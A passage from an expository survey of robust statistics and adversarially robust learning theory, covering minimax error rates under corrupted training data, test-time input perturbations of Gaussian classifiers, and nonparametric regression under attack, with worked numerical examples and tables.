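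The gain comes from examples with large inputs. With a single input variable, false responses can cause an error of order $\sigma\kappa$ in the height of the regression line. At inputs of size $t$, this corresponds to a slope error of only $\sigma\kappa/t$. The learner can therefore discard all examples with $|x|<t$ and apply median regression to the rest. Because Gaussian inputs beyond $t$ are exponentially rare, $t$ can grow only like $\sqrt{\log n}$, which explains the logarithm. In several dimensions, the method applies the same cut to the regression depth, separately in each direction. The method can rely on extreme points, which robust statistics usually advises distrusting, because the inputs are known to be genuine.

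In the fourth row, the adversary removes this advantage by concentrating corruption on the most informative inputs. To hide a difference $\delta$ in slope at an input $x$, it must corrupt a share of the responses there proportional to $\delta|x|/\sigma$. If this share is capped at $\kappa$ for every input, the learner can detect the difference at large inputs. If only the average share has to stay below $\kappa$, the adversary can corrupt more responses at large inputs and fewer at small ones, and so hide a difference of order $\sigma\kappa$ at every input.

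Consistency of this kind has little practical value. With $\sigma=1$, $d=10$ and $\kappa=0.1$, and ignoring constants, the perturbation term falls only from 0.046 at a hundred thousand examples to 0.027 at a billion. There is also a computational obstacle. Diakonikolas and colleagues study statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of bounded functions and include many forms of gradient descent. To get the error substantially below $\sigma\kappa$, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or the precision of a sample whose size is $d$ raised to a power that grows with the square of the improvement. When only the responses are corrupt, median regression, which a linear program solves quickly, already achieves $\sigma(\sqrt{d/n}+\kappa)$. In practice, the perturbation probably adds an error of about $\sigma\kappa$ in that setting too.

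Restricting the outliers has a similar effect in mean estimation. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) considers outliers drawn from shifted copies of the clean distribution, such as readings from sensors with a false zero point. The mean of Gaussian data can then be estimated consistently. According to *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026), reaching an error of $\tau$ takes roughly $d/\tau^2+e^{c/\tau^2}$ examples for some constant $c$, so here too the error eventually falls only like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

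### Up to half the data

The rate with $\sigma\kappa$ holds while $\kappa$ stays clear of $1/2$. At $1/2$ the problem breaks down, because two different means can produce the same corrupted sample however far apart they are. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, determine what happens on the way there. For the strong adversary and a Gaussian mean in $d$ dimensions, the minimax squared error has the rate

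$$\max\Big\{\frac{\sigma^2d}{n(1-2\kappa)},\ \ \sigma^2\kappa^2\log\frac{e}{1-2\kappa}\Big\}.$$

Contamination also affects the statistical term by shrinking the effective sample size from $n$ to $n(1-2\kappa)$. Suppose the learner must choose between two candidate means. The adversary replaces $\kappa n$ examples with ones that favour the wrong candidate. These cancel out as many genuine examples, leaving only $n-2\kappa n$ to distinguish the two means.

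If we again ignore constants and set $\sigma=1$, $d=10$ and $n=1000$, the two terms are 0.011 and 0.003 at $\kappa=0.05$, 0.05 and 0.42 at $\kappa=0.4$, and 0.5 and 1.2 at $\kappa=0.49$. The perturbation term grows slowly even near the breakdown point because a normal distribution has such thin tails that two of them a few standard deviations apart barely overlap, and an adversary needs almost half of the data to make them look alike.

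### Smooth functions and heavy-tailed noise

In all these results the clean noise is Gaussian. Li and Neykov (2026), in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression*, show how the error changes under weaker assumptions about the noise. They let the strong adversary replace whole input–response pairs and allow any star-shaped function class, meaning one that contains a function that can be joined to every other member by a straight line within the class. Examples include classes of smooth functions, monotone functions and sparse linear models. The squared error again has a statistical term, for instance $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for $\beta$-smooth functions, and a perturbation term. If the noise is only assumed to have finite variance, the perturbation term is of order $\kappa$. If the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the class satisfies a further condition, the perturbation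 term lies between $\kappa^2$ and $\kappa^2\log^2(e/\kappa)$. At $\kappa=0.05$, $\kappa$ is 20 times as large as $\kappa^2$.

A small example shows where the larger term comes from. Suppose that in one world every response is 0. In the other, a response is 0 with probability $1-\kappa/2$ and otherwise takes the large value $\sigma\sqrt{2/\kappa}$. The variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in both worlds, but the mean in the second is $\sigma\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. In a large sample, the adversary's budget is nearly always enough to replace all the rare large values with zeros. Removing these genuine values, without planting any outliers, makes the two worlds look the same. The learner then cannot detect the difference between the means, whose square is $\sigma^2\kappa/2$.

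The further condition on the class also matters. It requires, roughly, that two functions in the class never differ only on a small part of the input space. Li and Neykov show what goes wrong without it. In their example, the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, the noise is Gaussian, and the zero function is compared with one that equals 1 on $[0,\kappa/2]$ and 0 elsewhere. About $\kappa n/2$ examples fall in that interval, and the adversary can replace all of them unless their number exceeds $\kappa n$, which has probability at most $e^{-\kappa n/6}$. Nothing in the remaining data distinguishes the two functions, and their squared distance is $\kappa/2$.

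A $\beta$-smooth function cannot jump like that, but in $d$ dimensions it can have a bump of width $\kappa^{1/d}$ and height $\kappa^{\beta/d}$, which the adversary can erase in the same way. The squared error is then at least of order $\kappa^{1+2\beta/d}$, even with Gaussian noise. For a Lipschitz function of one variable this is $\kappa^3$, which is negligible compared with $\kappa^2$. With ten variables it is $\kappa^{1.2}$, close to the rate for noise assumed only to have finite variance.

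## Separating two Gaussian classes when test inputs are attacked

Clean training data do not protect a predictor if an adversary alters its inputs once it is in use. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many training examples a learner needs against such an attack. In their main model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

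$$x=y\theta+\sigma g,$$

where $g$ is standard normal noise in $d$ dimensions. The vector $\theta$, which the learner does not know, has length $\sqrt d$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. At test time, the attacker may change every coordinate of the input by at most $r$, much as one might slightly brighten or darken every pixel of an image.

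### One example or many

A natural learner reverses the sign of the examples labelled negative, then averages all the examples to get $w=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$. It labels a new input $x$ with the sign of $w\cdot x$.

Without an attack, this works even with $n=1$, although the noise in each coordinate of $w$ can then be much larger than the signal. The signal terms in $w\cdot x$ add up to $d$, while the noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is only of order $\sigma^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a single example gives an error of at most 1%, with high probability, if $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/10.7$. For large $d$, the true limit is about $0.65\,d^{1/4}$ by direct calculation.

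The attacker undoes the cancellation by moving every coordinate by $r$ against the sign of $w_i$, which shifts the inner product by $r\sum_i|w_i|$. After one example, the coordinates of $w$ are mostly noise and this sum is about $0.8\,\sigma d$, so the shift exceeds the signal once $0.8\,r\sigma$ exceeds 1. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in $w$ to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, and the signal is again larger than the shift when $n$ exceeds about $0.64\,r^2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, the required number of examples grows like $r^2\sqrt d$.

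The following table evaluates the averaging classifier for $\sigma=d^{1/4}/2$, $r=1/2$ and a $\theta$ whose coordinates are all $\pm1$.

| $d$ | Ordinary error, one example | Robust error, one example | Examples for 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.004% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003% | over 99.9% | 60 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.003% | over 99.9% | 510 |

The paper proves that $64\,r^2\sqrt d$ examples bring the robust error down to 1% with high probability when $\sigma\le d^{1/4}/32$ and $r$ is between $d^{-1/4}/4$ and $1/4$. For smaller $r$, one example is enough.

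### Why a better learner does not help

For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution. Given the training data, $\theta$ is then normal with mean

$$m=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,w.$$

Given only these data, the next positive example is normally distributed around $m$ and the next negative example around $-m$, with the same covariance. If no coordinate of $m$ is larger than $r$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. The two classes then have the same distribution, so every classifier has an expected error of at least one half.

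The attack works because the learner does not know $\theta$. Most coordinates of $\theta$ are larger than $1/4$ in absolute value, so for large $d$ and $r\le1/4$, someone who knew $\theta$ would still classify almost perfectly. The attacker needs no access to the classifier, because the same perturbation works against every classifier. The bound therefore also covers a distribution shift in which the class means move by up to $r$ in each coordinate.

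The coordinates of $m$ have variance $n/(\sigma^2+n)$, and the largest of $d$ normal variables is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ standard deviations from zero. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the expected robust error is at least $\frac12(1-\frac1d)$ as long as

$$n\le\frac{r^2\sigma^2}{8\log d}.$$

When $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, the required number of examples is between the orders $r^2\sqrt d/\log d$ and $r^2\sqrt d$. The constants are too loose for predictions about actual data sets. For example, with $r=1/4$ and $\sigma=0.65\,d^{1/4}$, the noisiest case in which one example still gives 1% ordinary error, the lower bound rules out robust learning from a single example only above about 26 million dimensions. An image in the CIFAR-10 benchmark has 3,072.

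### Binary features

In the same paper's second model, the gap depends on the kind of classifier. Both $\theta$ and $x$ have coordinates $\pm1$, and each coordinate of $x$ equals $y\theta_i$ with probability $\frac12+b$ and $-y\theta_i$ otherwise. When the bias $b$ is at least about $1.23\,d^{-1/4}$, one example is again enough to achieve at most 1% ordinary error with high probability.

Linear classifiers are fragile in this model. If $r$ exceeds $3b$, every one of them has a robust error of at least $1/6$, however much data the learner has. For $r$ below $3b$, a linear classifier still has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12-\gamma$, for any $\gamma$ between 0 and $\frac12$, if

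$$n\le\frac{r^2\gamma^2}{5000\,b^4\log(4d/\gamma)}.$$

With $b$ and $r$ both of order $d^{-1/4}$, this is of order $\sqrt d/\log d$, nearly the same growth as in the Gaussian model.

Replacing each coordinate by its sign before classifying removes the problem, because this nonlinear step restores the original input exactly whenever $r<1$. One training example is then enough to learn a robust classifier. Without this step, linear classifiers fail above $r=0.37$ when $d=10{,}000$ and $b=0.123$. No such step can avoid the lower bound in the Gaussian model, because that bound holds for all classifiers.

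### Image experiments

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same gap in three image datasets: MNIST, with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training photographs of animals and vehicles; and SVHN, with more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They trained convolutional networks on attacked images and tested them with a 20-step gradient attack.

On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to the training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network fitted the whole training set even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% on unaltered ones. The network therefore failed to generalise its robustness from training to test images, as the theory predicts, although an unsuitable network design could have the same effect. Later networks have far exceeded 47% robust accuracy.

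They then repeated the training on subsets of increasing size. At each size and attack radius, they kept the best result over several training radii and, on SVHN, two network sizes. On all three data sets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. Only SVHN was large enough for ordinary accuracy to level off, which it did well before robust accuracy.

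MNIST images resemble the binary model because they are almost black and white. Replacing the first layer of the network with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

### The signal that survives an attack

A fixed target such as 1% error does not show how fast a learner approaches the best attainable robust error. Dan and colleagues derived that rate in 2020 for Gaussian classes with means $\pm\mu$ and any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and for attacks limited in any norm. They define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio as

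$$S=2\min_{\|z\|\le r}\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)}.$$

Here $S$ is the distance between the class means, in units of the noise, after the attacker has pushed them together as far as the budget allows. The robust benchmark equals $\Phi(-S/2)$. In the earlier example of the overheating furnace, the attack lowers $S$ from 4 to 2.

How far an attack lowers $S$ depends on how the signal is spread over the coordinates. Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\Sigma$ is the identity, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.06. One problem has a mean of 0.06 in every coordinate, and another has a mean of 6 in the first coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Without an attack, both have $S=12$ and an error of about one in a billion. The attack cancels the signal in the first problem, so no classifier can do better than guessing, but it lowers $S$ only to 11.88 in the second.

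The $d/n$ rate of the minimax excess over the robust benchmark carries a factor that depends on $S$. The full order is

$$e^{-\left(\frac18+o(1)\right)S^2}\,\frac dn,$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $S$ grows. For the lower bound, let the attacker shift the two classes by $-z$ and $+z$, with the minimising $z$. What remains is an ordinary classification problem with means $\pm(\mu-z)$. Every ordinary problem with separation $S$ arises in this way, so learning under attack is at least as hard as ordinary learning at the same $S$, for which a lower bound was already known.

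The upper bound follows from the error in estimating the linear classifier's direction, which is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Since the best direction maximises the separation that survives the attack, a small deviation reduces that separation only by the order of the deviation squared, here $S\,d/n$. The resulting increase in the error rate is roughly this loss multiplied by the slope of the normal distribution function, which contributes the factor $e^{-S^2/8}$.

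For example, suppose the mean has length 3 in $d=100$ dimensions, with unit noise in every direction and an attack of Euclidean length $r$. A learner who knows the covariance and uses the averaged direction $w$ has approximately the following excess errors, in percentage points.

| $r$ | $S$ | Robust benchmark | Excess, $n=1{,}000$ | Excess, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.13% | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
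| 1 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.40 | 0.040 |

In every row, using ten times as much data reduces the excess by a factor of ten. The attack multiplies the excess by $e^{r\|\mu\|-r^2/2}$, which is 12 at $r=1$ and 55 at $r=2$, so at $r=2$ the learner needs 55 times as many examples to reach the same excess as without an attack. This factor stays bounded if $r$ is at most of order $1/\|\mu\|$, but it can be exponential in $d$ when the signal is strong and the attack is large.

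The rate $d/n$ describes how quickly the remaining error vanishes once $n$ is much larger than $d$. The $\sqrt d$ result of Schmidt and colleagues applies when $n$ is far below $d$, so the two are consistent.

Dan and colleagues attain the rate in general by estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, computing the attacker's best shift $\hat z$ for these estimates, and classifying with the direction $\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu-\hat z)$. Plain averaging does not always attain it. For example, suppose there are 50 features with unit noise, with a mean of 1.1 in the first and 0.1 in each of the others, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.1. The best robust classifier uses only the first feature and has a robust error of 15.9%. Averaging converges to a direction that uses all 50 features, and its robust error stays at 19.9% even with unlimited data. With a Euclidean attack and equal noise in all directions,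 as in the table, averaging converges to the best robust direction, and the learner does not need to know $r$.

### When more data widen the gap

In the example with 50 features, the robust classifier has an ordinary error of 13.6%, compared with 9.6% for the classifier that ignores the attack. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that such a difference can grow as the training set grows. They compare ERM with robust ERM on unaltered test data, using Gaussian classes, the loss $-y\,w\cdot x$ and weights between $-1$ and $1$.

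With this loss, each feature can be treated separately. ERM gives a feature the weight $+1$ or $-1$, according to the sign of its estimated mean. Robust ERM does the same if the estimate exceeds $r$ in absolute value, and otherwise gives the feature weight 0. For a single feature with mean 1 and noise $\sigma=2$, the expected difference in ordinary loss is as follows.

| $n$ | $r=0.9$ | $r=1.1$ |
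|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

With very few examples, the estimated mean varies so much that it usually exceeds $r$, and ERM and robust ERM choose the same weight. By $n=25$, ERM almost always has the right sign, but at $r=0.9$ robust ERM still drops the feature about 40% of the time, because the estimate varies around 1 and often falls below 0.9. With enough data the estimate stays above 0.9, so robust ERM keeps the feature and the gap closes. At $r=1.1$, more data instead keep the estimate below $r$, so robust ERM always drops the feature and the gap keeps growing towards its limit.

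For equally informative features with mean $\mu_0$ and $r<\mu_0$, Chen and colleagues show that the gap grows at least until $n$ reaches

$$\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\ 2\log\frac{1}{1-r/\mu_0}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu_0}\Big)^2,$$

which is about 18 at $r=0.9$ in the example. This point moves off to infinity as $r$ approaches $\mu_0$. In their simulations of linear regression with one Gaussian input, the gap grew over the whole plotted range, up to 20 examples, even at $r=0.05$.

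The result concerns an unusual loss, which measures the average margin rather than the error rate. A classifier that drops some of many equally good features may make hardly any more errors. Dropping a feature is also right when $r>\mu_0$, since an attacker could reverse which class it indicates. In that case, the gap grows because a larger sample makes robust ERM drop such features more consistently, as robustness requires.

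### Beyond the early Gaussian results

These results from 2018 to 2020 rely heavily on the assumed distributions. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, requires only that the data do not pile up at any single value when projected onto a line. The benchmark is the best linear classifier under the same attack, and the excess is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}$$

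for every norm and every $r$. Even without an attack, no learner can improve on $\sqrt{d/n}$ under such weak assumptions, so the attack adds no perturbation term to the rate. The price of dropping the Gaussian assumption is considerable: with $d=20$ and $n=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.045 and $d/n$ is 0.002.

A linear classifier with suitably scaled weights withstands the attack on an example exactly when $y\,w\cdot x$ exceeds $r$. Counting robust errors therefore means counting points on the wrong side of a shifted hyperplane, and these shifted rules have a VC dimension of at most $4d$. The average robust error on the training set is then close to the true robust risk for all linear classifiers at once, which makes robust ERM statistically good enough. But robust ERM is hard to compute, because the error count jumps as $w$ changes and no convex loss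 reliably substitutes for it. Dohmatob smooths the jump by an amount that shrinks as $n$ grows. No theorem guarantees that the algorithm finds the global minimum of the smoothed loss, but it did in Dohmatob's simulations.

An attack can still slow learning on problems that would otherwise be unusually easy. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes with a clear gap between them. For such classes, the ordinary error of a maximum-margin classifier falls like $1/n$ in any dimension $d$, while the robust error of any learner can be of order $d/n$.

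Some of the additional examples can be unlabelled. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a result for the model of Schmidt and colleagues in which a single labelled example, together with enough unlabelled ones, gives a robust error of at most 1%. The learner uses the labelled example to build a classifier with low ordinary error, labels the remaining inputs with it, and then averages all the examples.

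The $\sqrt d$ gap also appears in transformers, the architecture used in language models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. The tasks are random rotations of one pair of Gaussian classes, and the attack has Euclidean length proportional to $\sqrt d$. To come within the same fixed distance of the benchmark for each setting, the model needs one example when there is no attack and on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples when there is.

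After adversarial training on $T$ tasks, the model's excess over the robust benchmark on a new task is at most of order $1/\sqrt T+1/n$, even though the $n$ examples of that task are clean. Ordinary training leaves a constant excess, even with unlimited tasks and examples, whenever the best ordinary and best robust directions differ. Kumano also trained standard six-layer transformers on two-class image tasks and tested them on classes absent from training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%.

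## Estimating a smooth function when test inputs are attacked

Peng and Yang determined how large the error under attack must be in regression when only the smoothness of the true function is known. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) credits them with the first minimax rates for Hölder classes under attacks on test inputs.

The $n$ training examples are clean, unlike the corrupted responses in linear regression above. Each response is $Y=f(X)+\xi$, where $f$ is $\beta$-smooth on the cube $[0,1]^d$. The density of the inputs lies between two positive constants, so no region of the cube lacks examples. The noise $\xi$ has mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. At test time, the adversary replaces $X$ by any point $X'$ of a set $A(X)$, which contains $X$ and reaches at most a distance $r$ from it. The adversarial squared error of an estimate $\hat f$ is

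$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{X'\in A(X)}\big(\hat f(X')-f(X)\big)^2,$$

where the expectation runs over training sets and test inputs. The adversary may know $f$ and $\hat f$ but not the noise in the future response. The expression is therefore the worst-case expected squared prediction error minus the noise variance, which makes it an excess over the ordinary benchmark. Its minimax rate is

$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}.$$

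The upper bound covers every attack of radius $r$. The lower bound requires that the adversary can move inputs by a constant fraction of $r$ along one fixed direction, except where the edge of the cube prevents it. Balls in all the usual norms satisfy this condition, as does an attack on a single coordinate, so the shape of the attack set does not affect the rate.

### Average error and local worst-case error

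The upper bound starts from a comparison at the altered input. Since $(a+b)^2\le 2a^2+2b^2$,

$$\sup_{x'\in A(x)}\big(\hat f(x')-f(x)\big)^2\ \le\ 2\sup_{x'\in A(x)}\big(\hat f(x')-f(x')\big)^2+2\sup_{x'\in A(x)}\big(f(x')-f(x)\big)^2.$$

The last term, the perturbation term, comes from squaring the amount the true function varies within the attack radius, and no choice of estimator changes it. For $\beta\le1$ this variation is at most of order $r^\beta$. For $\beta>1$ the function has a bounded slope, so the variation is at most of order $r$.

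The other term is the local worst-case error, the largest error of the estimate anywhere within the adversary's reach. Classical regression theory mostly bounds the average error, which can be small even when the local worst-case error is large. Suppose the true function is 0 on $[0,1]$ and the estimate is also 0, except at isolated points spaced $2r$ apart, where it equals 1. A random test input hits one of these points with probability zero, so the average squared error is zero. But the adversary can move practically every input onto one of them, so the adversarial error is 1. Peng and Yang give an example of this kind with $r=e^{-n}$, which shows that even an attack whose radius shrinks exponentially fast can cause a large error in an estimator with the best possible average error.

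A bound on the sup-norm error, the largest error anywhere in the cube, would be sufficient. For $\beta$-smooth functions, the best sup-norm rate is $(\log n/n)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, which is only a logarithmic factor worse than the best average rate. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, used this route to bound the adversarial squared error, but did not settle whether the logarithm was necessary. It is unnecessary because the adversary can search only the neighbourhood of each test input and the risk averages over test inputs, so the estimate can be poor in a few places without worsening the rate.

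### Why no learner can do better

A sum of two terms is at most twice the larger one, so it is enough to prove a lower bound for each term separately. The adversary can always leave the inputs unchanged, so the adversarial error is at least the ordinary error, which has the minimax rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. We still need a lower bound for the perturbation term.

Suppose an adversary who perturbs $x$ can produce predictions ranging from $l$ to $u$. The target $f(x)$ is a single number, so either $l$ or $u$ differs from it by at least $(u-l)/2$. A predictor with low adversarial error must therefore be nearly constant over distances of order $r$. It must also be close to $f$, since the adversary may leave $x$ unchanged. No predictor can do both if $f$ varies over such distances.

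For $\beta\le1$, Peng and Yang use a function that repeats a flat stretch, a rise, a plateau and a fall, each of length $2r$, across the cube. The smoothness condition allows a height of order $r^\beta$. A predictor that ignores this pattern has an average error of that order, and the adversary can change the output of a predictor that follows it by the same order. The pattern has plateaus because a predictor could cut off sharp peaks with almost no effect on its average error. For $\beta>1$, smoothness would force such a pattern to be much lower than $r$, so Peng and Yang use a function that rises only once, with a slope that does not depend on $r$. Over much of the cube, this function varies by order $r$ within the adversary's reach.

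This argument applies even to a learner who knows $f$, so more data cannot reduce the perturbation term. Such a learner can still reduce the error by a constant factor by adjusting its predictions. In their sup-norm paper, Peng and Yang show that the ideal prediction at an observed input is the midpoint between the largest and smallest values that $f$ takes at the inputs it could have come from. For $f(x)=|x|$ and an observed input of 0, the original input may lie up to $r$ away, so the value of $f$ there is between 0 and $r$. Predicting $r/2$ instead of $f(0)=0$ halves the largest possible error.

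A learner who does not know $f$ can estimate it first and then take midpoints of the estimate. The resulting sup-norm error is at most the ordinary sup-norm error of the first estimate plus the ideal error. One simulation used two inputs, 200 examples and a true function equal to the distance from the centre of a square. Taking midpoints lowered the adversarial error of local linear regression from 0.0273 to 0.0221, while a ridge penalty on the local slopes lowered it only to 0.0271. The penalty flattens each local fit but does not limit the differences between neighbouring fits.

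The direction of an attack matters when the function is smoother in some directions than in others. If the smoothness along coordinate $i$ is $\beta_i\le1$ and the adversary can move that coordinate by up to $r_i$, the perturbation term of the sup-norm rate is the largest $r_i^{\beta_i}$. With $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=1/2$, an attack of size 0.01 makes this term about 0.01 if it moves the first coordinate and about 0.1 if it moves the second.

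### The critical radius

The two terms of the squared-error rate are equal at the critical radius

$$r=n^{-\frac{1}{2\beta+d}}\ \text{ if }\beta\le1,\qquad r=n^{-\frac{\beta}{2\beta+d}}\ \text{ if }\beta\ge1.$$

Attacks below this radius leave the order of the error unchanged. For $n=1{,}000{,}000$, ignoring constants, the critical radius takes the following values.

| | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=4$ |
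|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d=1$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| $d=10$ | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

For a Lipschitz function, the critical radius rises from 0.01 with one input to about 0.32 with ten because the sampling error is larger, not because functions of many variables resist attacks better. An attack with $r=0.1$ adds about 0.01 to the squared error in both cases. This increases the total about a hundredfold with one input, where the sampling error is only 0.0001, but by only about a tenth with ten inputs, where the sampling error is already 0.1. The learner would need $10^{12}$ examples to reduce the ten-input sampling error to 0.01.

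The comparison also depends on measuring the attack by its Euclidean length. An adversary who can move each of ten coordinates by 0.1 can move the input a Euclidean distance of $0.1\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$, which is exactly the critical radius.

Along each row of the table, the critical radius rises until $\beta=1$ and then falls. When $d=1$ and $r=0.001$, both terms equal 0.001 at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=1$ the statistical term is $10^{-4}$, but the perturbation term is only $10^{-6}$, because smoother functions change less over short distances. The adversary therefore needs a larger radius to make a difference. Above $\beta=1$ the perturbation term stays at $r^2$, because a function with any number of derivatives can still slope steadily upwards. The statistical term continues to fall, so smaller attacks begin to matter.

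### An estimator that attains the rate

Peng and Yang attain the rate with a piecewise local polynomial estimator. It divides the cube into cells of width about $h$. For each cell, it fits one polynomial by weighted least squares to the training examples within a distance $h$ of the cell's centre, and it uses that polynomial for every input in the cell. The degree must be at least the largest integer below $\beta$. When a neighbourhood contains too few examples to determine the coefficients reliably, a small ridge term stabilises the fit. The bandwidth is of the order

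$$h=\max\big(r,\ n^{-\frac{1}{2\beta+d}}\big).$$

Using one polynomial per cell rules out isolated spikes, since a polynomial with moderate coefficients cannot jump between neighbouring points. With a bandwidth of at least $r$, the adversary can reach only a limited number of cells, so it cannot pick the worst of very many separate fits. The wider bandwidth adds bias of order $r^\beta$, which is no larger in order than the variation the adversary already exploits. In classification, Zhang and colleagues need the larger bandwidth $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$.

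For $\beta\le1$, the bandwidth starts to grow at the critical radius, while for smoother functions it starts to grow only above it. With $d=1$, $\beta=2$ and a million examples, an attack raises the order of the error once $r$ exceeds about 0.004, but the ordinary bandwidth of about 0.06 remains the right choice until $r$ exceeds that bandwidth. Between these two radii, the learner can't reduce the order of the added error by adjusting the bandwidth.

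The formula for $h$ requires $r$ and $\beta$, which a learner rarely knows. Peng and Yang therefore also choose the bandwidth from the data by Lepski's method. At each location, the procedure computes fits for a range of bandwidths and selects the widest one that agrees with all narrower ones up to their random error. As long as widening the neighbourhood only averages out noise, the fits agree. Once the wider neighbourhood blurs the function, they start to differ. The resulting rate is

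$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}.$$

Not knowing $r$ or $\beta$ thus multiplies the statistical term by at most a logarithmic factor. Whether any method can avoid this factor is an open question. The procedure does not need $r$ because the perturbation term comes from the true function, and the learner only has to estimate that function well throughout every neighbourhood. Both versions use ordinary least squares within neighbourhoods and never compute a worst-case training loss.

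### Fitting noisy training data exactly

Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly, noise included. This need not make the average error worse. Some interpolating estimators attain the optimal ordinary rate by following a good smooth fit almost everywhere and passing through the training responses on very narrow spikes. The example of the isolated points suggests that an adversary can exploit such spikes, and Peng and Yang (2026) calculate the resulting damage in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*.

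They consider all estimators that come within a tolerance $\delta$ of every training response, so that $|\hat f(X_i)-Y_i|\le\delta$. To see the effect, let the true function be zero. The estimate at $X_i$ must then be at least $|\xi_i|-\delta$ in absolute value. An adversary who can reach several training inputs moves the test input to the one with the largest noise. This adds the following term to the minimax rate:

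$$\int_{[0,1]^d}\mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The term has no counterpart when the responses are free of noise.

With Gaussian noise and a tolerance of at most a constant times $\sigma$, the additional error is of order $nr^d$ while $nr^d$ is small. Here $nr^d$ is roughly the probability that some training input lies within reach of the attack, and the squared error at such an input is of order $\sigma^2$. Once $r$ is of order $n^{-1/d}$, the typical distance between neighbouring training inputs, the error no longer converges to zero. When $nr^d$ exceeds a constant multiple of $\log n$, the error grows like $\log(nr^d)$, and predicting zero everywhere eventually does better.

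For a Lipschitz function of one variable and a million examples, an attack begins to affect the rate of an interpolating estimator at a radius of about $10^{-10}$, compared with 0.01 for an estimator that does not interpolate. The interpolating estimator fails to converge from a radius of about $10^{-6}$. With ten input variables, its two radii rise to 0.2 and 0.25, not far below the 0.32 at which an attack begins to affect the other estimator's rate. This is because training inputs in high dimensions are so far apart that a small attack rarely moves a test input onto one.

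A tolerance above a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$ removes the additional error, but fitting the data that loosely hardly counts as interpolation. The largest of a million Gaussian noise terms is about five standard deviations, and a tolerance of that size does not force the estimate to follow the noise. If the tolerance grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$ by a factor of a power of $\log n$, and $r$ is at least of order $n^{-1/d}$, the error falls more slowly than any power of $n$.

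Peng and Yang compared six methods in a simulation with the function $x^3-x$ on $[-2,2]$, noise of variance 0.5 and 80 training examples. The table gives median squared errors over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Fit to training responses | No attack | $r=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| local polynomial | unconstrained | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| the same, altered at the training inputs | within 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
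| the same, altered at the training inputs | within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| local polynomial with singular weights | exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| nearest neighbour | exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| two-layer network with the smallest weights | exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods differ only at the training inputs, so comparing them isolates the effect of interpolation. They are equally accurate without an attack, but under attack the one that fits the training data most closely has three times the error of the unconstrained one. The method with singular weights gives a training example unlimited weight at its own input. It attains the optimal ordinary rate, but the attack multiplies its error by nine. The network's results are less informative because it was already inaccurate without an attack and its results varied widely between repetitions.

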